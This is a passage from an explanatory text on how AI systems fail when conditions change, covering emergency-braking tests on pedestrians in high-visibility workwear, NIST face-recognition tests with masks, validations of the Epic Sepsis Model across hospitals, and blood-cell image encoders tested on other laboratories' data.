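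The collision rates of 84% and 88% depend on the mix of outfits and lighting that the researchers chose, so they are not estimates of how often these cars hit people. A test with more white clothes and fewer reflective strips would have given the Honda a lower rate. The paper behind the announcement, *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2024), covers three car models, which is too few to show how common the fault is. The zeros for reflective strips are the firmest result because they do not depend on the mix.

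Honda told Streetsblog USA that it would analyse the results to improve future models, and called the testing "non-standard". That description is accurate, but the standard test does not represent road workers, who dress differently from its dummy. Mazda said its engineers were already using the results, with special attention to pedestrians at night.

### Four newer cars and full workwear

The institute put its strips on black clothing, whereas road workers usually wear bright orange or yellow. The American Automobile Association (AAA), a motoring organisation, tested this kind of clothing for *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025). Its researchers dressed a dummy in a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material that met Class 3 of the US standard for high-visibility clothing. They tested four cars at 25 mph, by day and at night with low beams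 and no street lighting. Each car made five runs in each condition.

The same organisation had tested earlier versions of these four models at night in 2019, when none of them gave a warning or braked in any of 16 runs. In the new tests, they avoided the dummy in 12 of 20 night runs when it wore standard clothing, which is the 60% that AAA reports. The number of runs, out of five, in which each car avoided the dummy was as follows:

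| Car | Day, standard | Day, high-visibility | Night, standard | Night, high-visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord (2024) | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Toyota Camry (2025) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu (2025) | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Tesla Model 3 (2025) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| All four cars (of 20) | 18 | 19 | 12 | 13 |

At night, the Accord did worse when the dummy wore high-visibility workwear. It gave no warning, did not brake, and hit the dummy at full speed in every run. With the dummy in standard clothing, it had responded in three of five runs, avoiding the dummy twice and slowing to about 11 mph once. The Malibu and the Tesla did better with the workwear, so in the totals high-visibility clothing appears to make almost no difference or to help slightly.

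The Accord handled the same workwear without trouble by day, so neither the fluorescent colour nor the shape of the clothes was enough to cause the failure. It happened only when the clothing was combined with darkness. A developer who tested only workwear by day and standard clothing by night would have recorded five successes in the first test and two in the second, and would probably have concluded that darkness was the whole problem.

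Five runs with each type of clothing is a very small sample. If clothing had no effect and the Accord responded at random in three of its ten night runs, the chance that all three would be among the five runs with standard clothing is 10 in 120, or about 8%. The Malibu avoided four collisions at night, and the chance that at least three would be among the workwear runs is 26% under the same assumption, so its apparent improvement could easily be luck. The Accord's result would not be convincing alone, but IIHS had already found that a different Honda never slowed for reflective clothing, which makes a real effect much more likely.

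For the Tesla's daytime runs, "avoided" in the table reflects both the car and the test driver's reaction. With standard clothing, the car warned the driver in all five runs but never applied its emergency brakes. After each warning, the test drivers took their foot off the accelerator, which triggers an electric car's ordinary regenerative braking. That slowed the car enough to avoid the dummy in three runs, but in the other two it hit the dummy at about 16 mph. A driver who kept a foot on the pedal might have hit it all five times.

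AAA's *Nighttime Vehicle Pedestrian Detection Improves, But Risks Remain for Roadside Workers* (2025) reports that vehicles strike and kill an average of 23 roadside assistance workers a year. It does not say how many of those vehicles had automatic brakes, so the figure shows that these workers are at risk but not how many of the deaths resulted from missed detections. AAA asks carmakers and regulators to ensure that pedestrian detection systems work with all types of clothing.

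### How NIST tested face masks

The pandemic caused a similar change on a much larger scale. Early in 2020, people in many countries began wearing masks over the lower half of their faces, but face recognition software had been trained mostly on bare faces. Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A*, tested 89 algorithms that developers had sent to NIST between April 2019 and March 2020 without expecting the agency to test them on masks.

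The test concerned one-to-one matching, in which software decides whether two photos show the same person, as at a passport gate. The software turns each photo into a template, a compact record of the face's features, and computes a similarity score for the two templates. It declares a match if the score reaches a threshold T. This allows two kinds of error:

false non-match rate = same-person pairs scoring below T ÷ all same-person pairs

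false match rate = different-person pairs scoring T or higher ÷ all different-person pairs

Raising T reduces false matches, which let impostors in, but increases false non-matches, which shut out rightful travellers. For each algorithm, the group chose the T that gave one false match per 100,000 pairs of different people without masks, and kept it when they added the masks. These were the same conditions as in a system set up before the pandemic and not adjusted since.

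The 6.2 million photos, of about a million people, came from US government files. One photo in each pair was a good portrait from an application for immigration benefits. The other was a webcam picture from a border crossing, onto which software drew a mask of a chosen shape, colour and height. Drawing the masks let the group compare exactly the same faces with and without them, which would have been nearly impossible with real masks at this scale.

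Drawing the masks onto photos also made the test less realistic. The drawn masks fitted each face closely, had no patterns, and could not affect the camera's focus or exposure as a real mask might. The people in the photos were cooperating with the camera, so the results do not apply directly to surveillance footage.

### What the masks did to accuracy

Without masks, the most accurate algorithms failed to match about 0.3% of people to their own photos. With the mask that covered most of the face, the lowest failure rate was about 5%. At a gate used by 1,000 travellers, wrong rejections would rise from 3 to 50. Many otherwise good algorithms did much worse, and some with an error rate below 1% on bare faces failed on 20% to 50% of masked ones. In its public announcement, NIST said more loosely that even the best of the 89 algorithms had error rates between 5% and 50%.

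Later that year, the group presented *Evaluation of Face Recognition Accuracy for Subjects Potentially Wearing Face Masks* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020). Their slides label one algorithm's rise from 0.4% to 2.4% as "noteworthy" and another's rise from 1% to 43% as "typical".

The design of the mask mattered in several ways:

- Nose coverage. For the median algorithm, the false non-match rate rose by a factor of about 10 when the mask left the nose free, 25 when it covered the nose in the usual way, and 36 when it reached nearly to the eyes.
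- Shape. Masks as wide as the face produced roughly twice as many false non-matches as rounder ones.
- Colour. Most algorithms made more errors with black masks than with light-blue ones.

Ngan and colleagues do not know why mask colour affects accuracy. The camera's exposure can't explain it, because software painted the masks onto finished photos. Black and blue masks of the same shape also hide the same parts of the face, so the algorithms must process the visible pixels differently. This suggests that hiding the nose and mouth was not the only cause of the loss of accuracy.

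Some failures occurred before any comparison, because the software did not find a face or did not make a template from it. The group counted these as non-matches. It also notes that a second attempt, the usual remedy, may not help if an algorithm systematically fails on masks, just as extra frames do not help a camera that never recognises a certain kind of overalls.

False matches became slightly rarer, usually by less than a factor of two, so the masks did not make it easier for an impostor to pass. Operators could therefore lower the threshold only a little to accept more masked travellers before false matches became more common than they had been before the pandemic.

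### Newer algorithms

By November 2020, the same researchers had reported on 65 algorithms submitted to NIST after mid-March. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020) found that these algorithms' median false non-match rate with masks was around 25% lower than the earlier group's. Some developers had cut their own error rate by as much as a factor of 10, and the slides show one developer's rate falling from 43% to 5% by July. The best algorithms failed on 0.3% to 0.5% of bare faces and 2.4% to 5% of masked ones. Those masked error rates are about the same as the best algorithms' rates on bare faces in mid-2017.

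Some other new algorithms still failed on 10% to 40% of masked faces, despite error rates below 1% on bare ones. The median comparison also uses two different sets of algorithms, so part of the 25% could reflect which developers submitted in each period. The tenfold reductions are better evidence of real progress because they compare successive algorithms from the same developer.

The best results have since improved a great deal. *FRTE Face Masks Effects*, by Neurotechnology, a developer that takes part in the tests, reports on NIST's continuing evaluation as of December 2023, when it covered 263 submissions. The lowest failure rate was 0.60% on masked faces and 0.13% on bare faces. Both were measured at a setting that allows only one false match per million different-person pairs, which is stricter than the 2020 setting. The best software thus handled masked faces almost as well as the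 best software of 2020 had handled bare ones, though the lowest failure rate was still four to five times as high with masks.

### What an ordinary score can't reveal

Two of the pre-pandemic algorithms in Ngan and colleagues' first test, from the companies Dahua and Deepglint, had false non-match rates of 0.38% and 0.39% on bare faces, so a buyer would have considered them equal. With a wide, light-blue mask at the usual height, Dahua's algorithm failed to match 17.8% of faces and Deepglint's failed to match 2.4%. Testing on more bare faces would not have revealed this difference.

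The Toyota and the Chevrolet show the same thing with much less data. Both avoided every collision by day, in either kind of clothing. At night the Toyota still avoided every collision, but the Chevrolet hit the dummy in six of ten runs. When a test leaves out a condition, systems with the same score may handle that condition well, badly or not at all, so we can't assume that they all get worse by a similar amount.

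Tests may also influence what developers work on. IIHS says that carmakers are improving their systems' performance at night because its ratings now emphasise it. Greg Brannon, AAA's director of automotive research, told Streetsblog USA that carmakers have become better at passing the standard tests but that performance is worse outside them (*‘Embarrassment’: Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Still Flawed at Night*). The improvement from 0% to 60% at night is consistent with tests having this influence, though sensors might have improved anyway. If Brannon is right, adding one reflective jacket to the standard test could produce cars that stop for that jacket. The Mazda slowed for a jacket but ignored reflective strips, so passing such a test should not be treated as enough.

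### How far new data can repair the fault

Masks are the more encouraging case, since several developers fixed most of the problem within months of learning about it. However, NIST tests algorithms without examining how they work, and it had no information on which ones their developers had designed to handle masks. Training on masked faces is a likely explanation, because such data are easy to make. NIST used free software to draw masks on more than five million photos, and a developer could do the same to an existing collection without relabeling anyone. Changes to the algorithms' design could also have contributed. Ngan and colleagues outline one possible design, which detects whether a mask is present and, if so, compares only the region around the eyes.

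Reflective clothing is probably harder to add to old data. How brightly a strip shines depends on the headlights, the angle and the camera, so a white band pasted onto a photo would imitate it poorly. Simulation helped Ding and Luo's worksite detector very little with safety vests. Carmakers may need new recordings of people in this clothing at night, made with the sensors the cars use.

We can't tell from AAA's test whether Honda has since fixed its system. The Accord was a 2024 model, and although Honda confirmed that it had the company's most current braking system, it was designed before IIHS published its results in January 2025.

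Fixing one error can also make another worse. An employer whose staff keep failing a face check in masks might replace their stored photos with masked ones. At a fixed threshold, many algorithms wrongly reject fewer people when both photos show a mask. But for most of the algorithms NIST tested in 2020, false matches also became 10 to 100 times more frequent. With a 100-fold increase, a system set to accept one impostor in 100,000 would accept one in 1,000.

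Algorithms from the companies Idemia and Pensees were the two exceptions in the second test. Their false match rates stayed about the same whether both photos, one or neither showed a mask. Idemia's earlier algorithm had failed on 65% of faces in a typical wide mask, so a poor first result did not mean the developer could not solve the problem. If an employer used one of the other algorithms, the new photos would reduce complaints at the door, but no one would notice the rise in false matches unless someone also tested the system with pairs of different people in masks.

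## A sepsis predictor installed in hundreds of hospitals

The tests with masks and reflective clothing changed only what people wore. Moving a prediction tool to a new hospital changes much more. The new hospital's patients may be sicker than those in the source setting, its doctors may order tests earlier or later, its nurses may fill in different parts of the record, and its administrators may define the disease differently. All of this applies to the Epic Sepsis Model, a complete system that hundreds of US hospitals adopted and several research groups have since tested.

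Sepsis is a severe reaction to an infection in which the patient's organs start to fail. It contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague and doctors miss some cases. In 2018, Epic Systems, whose software holds the medical records of many American hospitals, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis from data already in their record.

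*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version as a penalised logistic regression that Epic developed on pooled data from three health care organisations. The model multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. The inputs include age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medications and procedures. The software updates the score every 15 or 20 minutes. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert, and Epic suggests a value from 5 to 8.

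### One alert in eight

Epic's information sheet gave the model an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the chance that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it, so guessing earns 0.5 and a perfect model earns 1. When Karandeep Singh and colleagues checked the scores of patients at their own hospital in Michigan, they found an AUC of 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Their 2021 study covered 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients, and sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospitalisations. With the alert set at a score of 6, the counts were:

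| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 843 of the 2,552 hospitalisations with sepsis, so its recall, which doctors call sensitivity, was 33%. It flagged 6,971 hospitalisations in total, so its precision, which doctors call positive predictive value, was 12%. Staff would have to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The model also raised false alarms in 6,128 of the 35,903 hospitalisations without sepsis, or 17%.

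Precision depends on recall r, the false alarm rate f and the share p of patients who have sepsis:

precision = r·p ÷ (r·p + f·(1 − p))

With r = 0.33, f = 0.17 and p = 0.066, this gives a precision of 12%, which matches what Singh's team found. In a hospital where only 2% of patients have sepsis, the same recall and false alarm rate would give a precision of about 4%, or one real case in 26 alerts. This change in the share of patients with sepsis is label shift, as in the earlier example of the two clinics.

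Many of the 843 correct alerts were for patients doctors were already treating. Only 183 were for patients who did not get antibiotics in time, so the hospital would have had 38 alerts for each patient the model might have helped.

Epic objected to the threshold of 6. In a statement printed in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said that a low threshold suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that attending physicians and nurses would want a higher one. This is a fair point about the false alarms, but 6 is within Epic's suggested range, and a higher threshold would have missed more than the 67% of cases that the model already missed. The AUC of 0.63 doesn't depend on the threshold.

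Alerts also come later at a higher threshold. Epic said this in reply to another study, according to *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. A hospital can reduce one of these problems by moving the threshold, but it can't solve both.

### Which patients count as septic, and from when

Singh gave two reasons for the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures. Epic counted every case that hospitals billed as sepsis, although billing habits differ between hospitals and departments. It also dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Singh said that Epic's definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients or hospitals, though he did not say that Epic's analysis was wrong.

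A different definition of sepsis can change the right answer for the same patient. Suppose a man has an infection and failing kidneys, but his doctors attribute the kidney failure to an older illness and nobody bills for sepsis. He may have sepsis by clinical criteria even though he doesn't by billing code. His vital signs and test results are the same under both definitions, so this is concept shift, which reweighting can't correct.

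The definition of onset time also affects whether an individual score counts as an early warning. If a patient meets the clinical criteria at noon, gets a high score at 2 p.m., and a doctor orders antibiotics at 3 p.m., the score is an hour early by Epic's definition but two hours late by Michigan's.

The 2021 test changed the hospital, the definition and the timing together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, isolated the definition. They ran the second version of Epic's model silently on 198,494 hospital encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals, and compared its scores with three definitions of sepsis:

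| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | CDC surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

The AUC varied by 0.09 depending on the definition of sepsis, even though the patients, doctors and software were the same. The hospital group had trained the model on Sepsis-3, yet the model ranked patients better under SEP-1. Average precision was highest for Sepsis-3 (0.24, against 0.16 for SEP-1 and 0.11 for the CDC's definition), partly because Sepsis-3 counts more patients as septic. Anyone comparing two sepsis models therefore has to check first which definition each test used.

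Dutta and colleagues also mention a test of the first version by Cull and colleagues, who identified sepsis by diagnosis codes and found an AUC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range. The result is what one would expect if Epic's figures were accurate for a definition of sepsis close to its own, but it isn't conclusive, because the patients were different too.

Even an agreed clinical definition may not match what doctors need. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey of 153 clinicians at three medical centres, who read vignettes from eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. A model that predicted Sepsis-3 three hours ahead would score well in a test, but its alert would come four hours after these clinicians would, on average, have started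 treatment.

### Scores that follow the doctor

Kamran and colleagues tested whether the first version could identify patients before doctors suspected sepsis. They examined 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis, and repeated the test several times, each time using fewer of the model's predictions. The last row excludes all predictions made after the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture (which looks for bacteria) or a lactate test (which can reveal that organs are short of oxygen).

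| Predictions included | AUC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

A precision of 5% is about what a hospital would get by choosing patients at random, since 4.9% of patients developed sepsis. The difference matters in most cases, because staff had ordered one of these tests or treatments before the patient met the criteria in 85% of the hospitalisations with sepsis.

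In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, says she suspects that some of the model's inputs reflect clinicians' own belief that a patient may have sepsis. The first version, for example, used antibiotics as an input. A score that rises after a doctor prescribes them may be accurate, but it comes too late to inform that doctor's decision.

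Part of the fall in accuracy occurs because earlier predictions also have less data to draw on. To estimate that effect, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without information about doctors' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 when they left out predictions made after the first sign of treatment. The AUC of Epic's model fell by 0.15, which is 0.06 more, and that difference is a rough estimate of how much Epic's model had gained from doctors' orders.

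Relying on orders also makes a model harder to move to another hospital. The model's weights are fixed, but how strongly an order indicates sepsis depends on local practice. An order for blood cultures is weak evidence in a hospital that takes them from nearly everyone with a fever, but close to a diagnosis where doctors wait until they are fairly sure a patient has sepsis.

Epic replied that other organisations had studied the same model with different workflows and reported better patient outcomes, according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. This is possible even if the model has a low AUC before treatment, because an alert might speed up care for a patient whom doctors suspect of having sepsis but have not yet treated. However, Dutta and colleagues know of only one study suggesting that the model improved outcomes. In that study, Cull and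 colleagues found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after a hospital introduced the alerts. They compared the periods before and after the change and identified patients by billing codes. If staff became more alert to sepsis and recorded more mild cases, the death rate would have fallen even without better treatment.

### Sicker patients are harder to tell apart

Researchers examined why the first version's accuracy varied across nine hospitals in one network, using more than 800,000 patient encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more patients with cancer. The researchers suggest that sepsis may be hard to distinguish from the other problems of very sick patients.

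Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) obtained the results for individual hospitals in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. The AUC was 0.54 and 0.56 in the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 in the two with the lowest rates, 4.0% and 4.8%. In the other five, it ranged from 0.60 to 0.70 with no clear relation to the sepsis rate, so the evidence for a link rests mostly on the two hospitals with the highest rates.

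A higher sepsis rate can't by itself explain the lower AUC. AUC measures how often a patient with sepsis scores higher than one without it, so it doesn't depend on how many there are of each. If only the rate had changed, precision would have risen and the AUC would have stayed the same. Either the patients within each group or how the hospitals recorded them must have differed too. In a cancer ward, for example, many patients without sepsis have abnormal blood counts and fast heart rates, so their scores overlap with those of septic patients.

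The same problem can occur within one hospital. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* found that 95.1% of clinical variables were statistically significantly associated with sepsis in the emergency department, but only 37.7% were in intensive care. Lactate was the only variable significantly associated with sepsis in all nine services. Significance depends partly on the number of patients, so a small unit will show fewer associations even if sepsis presents the same way there. Still, the weight a model gives a variable may be right for one department and wrong for another.

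Patients also change over time. According to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* (2021), sepsis alerts in 24 hospitals rose significantly when the pandemic began, even though the hospitals had fewer patients because operations were cancelled. A hospital that had validated the model in 2019 would have needed to check it again a few months later.

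Patel and colleagues pooled the results of three studies of the first version and got an AUC of 0.65, below Epic's range. Nine of the 11 results came from the same network, so that average is weak evidence about American hospitals in general. Another Epic model, the Deterioration Index, which predicts transfer to intensive care or death, did almost as well outside the source hospitals as in Epic's own tests, with a pooled AUC of 0.79 against 0.80.

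### The second version, tuned to each hospital

Epic told the journalist Anuja Vaidya that the studies in this review had mostly tested its first-generation models and that its current sepsis model allows for differences between sites. This second version, which Epic released in 2022, replaces the weighted sum with gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of earlier ones. Its developers trained it to predict Sepsis-3, and each hospital can train it further on its own records.

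Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it in four health systems, covering 227,091 encounters. All four had fine-tuned the model locally. The researchers used the same definition of sepsis everywhere and compared precision at the score that would find 60% of cases:

| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUC | Score needed to find 60% | Precision at that score |
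|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Comparing these figures with 0.63 exaggerates the improvement, because the 2021 study covered only hospitalised patients, while the new one also included people who went home from the emergency department. Most of them are easy to tell apart from patients with sepsis. When Wong and colleagues ran the first version on the new data, its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The second version still did better at every site.

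Dutta and colleagues' results show how much the AUC depends on which patients are included. For Sepsis-3, it was 0.89 across all encounters, 68% of which were emergency visits that ended without admission. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, it was 0.75.

Length of stay probably explains part of the difference between MetroHealth and Michigan. Half of MetroHealth's encounters lasted less than about five hours, and the median patient received 11 scores, compared with 93 at Michigan. A single score above the threshold counts as an alert for the whole encounter, so long stays give the model many more chances to raise a false alert. Michigan also had a smaller share of cases that began in the emergency department (39%, compared with 60% at MetroHealth), and sepsis that develops later in a stay is harder to predict.

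The threshold did not carry over either, because fine-tuning did not make the scores comparable across sites. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to find 60% of its cases, so it would have found fewer with Emory's threshold of 37.

The second version does better than the first on timing. When Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues also found little or no loss when they left out predictions made after orders for cultures or antibiotics. For Sepsis-3, however, leaving out predictions made after a lactate order lowered the AUC from 0.89 to 0.75. Average precision rose, so this exclusion may also have changed which patients remained in the comparison.

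False alarms are still common. Staff in the four systems would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would begin within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

The study also can't show that local tuning caused the improvement, because the algorithm and the definition of sepsis changed at the same time and no site tested the new model without tuning. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

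### Sepsis Watch at Summa Health

Duke University's Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning model built on Duke's own patients, held up better when tested at another health system. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested it on records of about 205,000 patients at four sites of Summa Health, a community health system. The AUC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960, a spread of about 0.05, half that of Epic's second version across its four systems.

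The test was less demanding in some ways. The four sites belong to one organisation, so they probably share many procedures, and some of the researchers had helped introduce Sepsis Watch at Duke. The test used past records, so no alert could influence what doctors did. Average precision was 0.18 to 0.25, about the same as Epic's second version at Mass General Brigham. Nurses at Summa Health would probably have seen many false alarms too, despite the higher AUC.

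Still, the result is evidence against a general rule that sepsis models fail outside the hospital that built them, though it doesn't explain why this one succeeded. Patients with sepsis may have been easier to tell from other patients at Summa Health than at a university hospital, or the model may have relied less on practices specific to one hospital.

### What local retraining can repair

Retraining helps with a change in patient mix when the old weights are wrong for the new patients. If fast heart rates are common among a hospital's cancer patients, a model trained there can learn to give a fast heart rate less importance. But it can't distinguish patients with sepsis from patients without it if their records look the same. In Dutta and colleagues' test, the locally trained model's AUC for predicting sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and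 0.76 in intensive care, where almost everyone is very ill.

When the outcome definition changes, a hospital can relabel its old records and train on those, which is technically simple. It is harder to find a definition that doesn't depend on the doctors the model is supposed to help. Sepsis-3, as these studies applied it, requires a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whose infection nobody noticed counts as not having sepsis. A model trained on local records with these labels learns to classify such patients the same way.

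Differences in how hospitals record data can be corrected for if they are consistent. Dutta and colleagues had to match Epic's inputs to their local names, and they took a blank oxygen entry to mean that the patient was breathing ordinary air. This works where nurses leave the field blank only for patients without extra oxygen. If some wards also leave it blank for patients on oxygen, the model gets the same input for two very different conditions.

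More training cannot fix the problem of missing or late data. Epic advises hospitals to ignore the second version's scores during the first hour unless a blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria within that hour without a blood count, and Wong and colleagues left them out of the test. If those patients count as missed, the threshold that finds 60% of the tested cases finds only 42% of all cases (0.60 × 0.70). A faster laboratory could improve that figure.

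The way staff respond to alerts can also distort measurements of the model's accuracy. If an alert prompts a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics for a patient who has no infection, the patient may then meet the definition of sepsis, and the alert counts as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results, although sepsis rates did not change after the new model went live. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the scores from staff. Their AUC for Sepsis-3 was within the range of the four systems, so the effect was probably small.

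Small hospitals may not have enough data to retrain the model. According to Patel and colleagues, Epic recommends at least 35,000 encounters. The two smallest hospitals in Dutta and colleagues' study had 11,215 between them in five and a half months, so each would need nearly three years to reach that number. By then the oldest records might describe patients and procedures that had since changed.

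All of these validations of Epic's model covered adults. Young children normally have much faster heart and breathing rates, so a children's emergency department would treat patients who resemble few of those in the adult data. Retraining the model on adult records from the same hospital group would not solve this. The department would need children's records labeled using a pediatric definition of sepsis.

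## Pretrained image models on another laboratory's images

A hospital with too few records to train its own model can start from one that someone else trained on a much larger collection. For images, the shared part is usually an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers called features. Developers train encoders, often on unlabeled images, so that images with similar content get similar features.

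A developer can freeze the encoder and train only a small classifier on its features. The simplest classifier, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum of the features for each category and picks the category with the highest sum. Full fine-tuning, which also changes the encoder, usually works better on images like those in the new training data, but it takes more computing power.

Broad pretraining makes image models more robust to some changes of setting, but an encoder can still score almost perfectly on one laboratory's images and do badly on another's.

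### Fifteen encoders and four sets of blood cells

Doctors use the proportions of different types of white blood cells in a sample to help diagnose infections and leukaemia. In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, Sharma and Tapadiva (2026) tested 15 frozen encoders on distinguishing five of these types. Four of the encoders were pretrained on images of blood cells, two on images of tissue slides and nine on broader image collections.

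For each encoder, they trained a linear probe on 70% of Acevedo, a public dataset from which they used 10,298 cell images. They tested it on the other 30% and then, without further training, on three datasets from elsewhere: Matek, MLL23 and Raabin. For one cell type, the score is

F1 = 2 · precision · recall ÷ (precision + recall)

and macro-F1 is the average over the five types, so rare cells count as much as common ones. These are some of the results:

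| Encoder | Acevedo | Matek | MLL23 | Raabin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DinoBloom-L (blood cells) | 0.997 | 0.648 | 0.552 | 0.385 |
| DinoBloom-S (blood cells) | 0.995 | 0.613 | 0.671 | 0.341 |
| RedDino (blood cells) | 0.994 | 0.544 | 0.704 | 0.450 |
| DINOv2-B (general) | 0.991 | 0.595 | 0.650 | 0.444 |
| Lunit-DINO (tissue) | 0.995 | 0.409 | 0.609 | 0.288 |
| Phikon (tissue) | 0.995 | 0.448 | 0.410 | 0.265 |

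All 15 encoders scored at least 0.98 on Acevedo, but on the other datasets scores ranged from 0.248 to 0.704. DinoBloom-L scored highest on both Acevedo and Matek but came fifth on Raabin and tenth on MLL23. Sharma and Tapadiva describe MLL23 as the most shifted dataset, although the encoders' average score was lower on Raabin (0.35) than on MLL23 (0.55). Sharma and Tapadiva also used each dataset in turn for training and tested the encoders on the other datasets. In 8 of these 12 tests, the encoder that had scored highest on images from the training dataset no longer ranked first.

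DinoBloom-L's tenth place is partly due to the set-up. Every encoder received images 224 pixels wide, but DinoBloom's default is 518. At that size, on a smaller sample of MLL23, its score rose from 0.56 to 0.63, which would put it near the middle of the ranking. It was still behind RedDino (0.65) and the smaller DinoBloom-S (0.70). The Acevedo scores may also be slightly too high, because the data were split by image, so cells from one patient could end up in both parts.

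The four datasets differ in scanner, stain, laboratory and patients, so the benchmark can't show which difference caused the failure. Simulated stain changes did not reproduce it. They barely changed DinoBloom's features, so a developer who tested only with altered colours would have missed the problem. On MLL23, the medium-sized DinoBloom-B recognised only 16% of lymphocytes and labelled 57% of them as neutrophils, the most common white blood cell. DINOv2-B recognised 82% in the same images.

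### Test images from the pretraining data

A good result on a public dataset is weaker evidence that an encoder will work on new images if it was trained on that dataset. DinoBloom's developers report training it on all of these datasets except Acevedo. They list one dataset only as "LabAnonymous", which Sharma and Tapadiva identified as MLL23, a set of 41,906 images from the Munich Leukemia Laboratory. DinoBloom-L therefore had its worst ranking on images it was pretrained on.

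Overlap evidently doesn't guarantee a good score, but DinoBloom-L might have done even worse without it. The benchmark can't be used to check this, because the only dataset DinoBloom had not trained on supplied the training images for the probes. The benchmark therefore has no clean test of DinoBloom on images from a new laboratory.

To test whether overlap can inflate a score, Sharma and Tapadiva fine-tuned a general encoder on labelled images from one dataset at a time. Fine-tuning on images from a given dataset raised the score on that dataset by 0.06 to 0.13 more than fine-tuning on images from another dataset. DinoBloom's pretraining used no labels, so the effect of overlap on its scores may have been smaller.

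### Confident errors

A laboratory might accept the classifier's confident answers and send the doubtful ones to a technician. This works only if wrong answers tend to have low confidence. Expected calibration error measures how closely confidence matches accuracy. It is calculated by grouping predictions by confidence, then averaging the gaps between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, weighted by group size. If a model classifies 100 cells with 90% confidence and gets 55 right, the gap for that group is 0.35.

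On Acevedo, the average error was 0.004. On the other three datasets it was 0.35, because the classifiers remained confident while their accuracy fell.

The usual correction, temperature scaling, divides the classifier's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. A larger constant gives lower confidence. Fitting the constant on Acevedo hardly helped, because confidence there was already accurate and the best constant was about 1. Fitting it on labelled images from the new dataset reduced the error to 0.10 with 16 images, 0.09 with 32, and 0.07 with all of them.

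A technician could make the confidence figures much more useful in an afternoon by dividing all the scores by the same number. This doesn't change which score is highest, so the classifier still makes the same mistakes, but with lower confidence.

### Adaptation without labels

Labelling takes an expert's time, so some methods adapt a model using only unlabelled images from the new laboratory. One common method standardises each feature by subtracting the new batch's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This makes sense if a new scanner shifts a feature by the same amount for every cell, and a shift in the averages was the main change Sharma and Tapadiva could measure. However, the batch mean also depends on which cells are in the batch.

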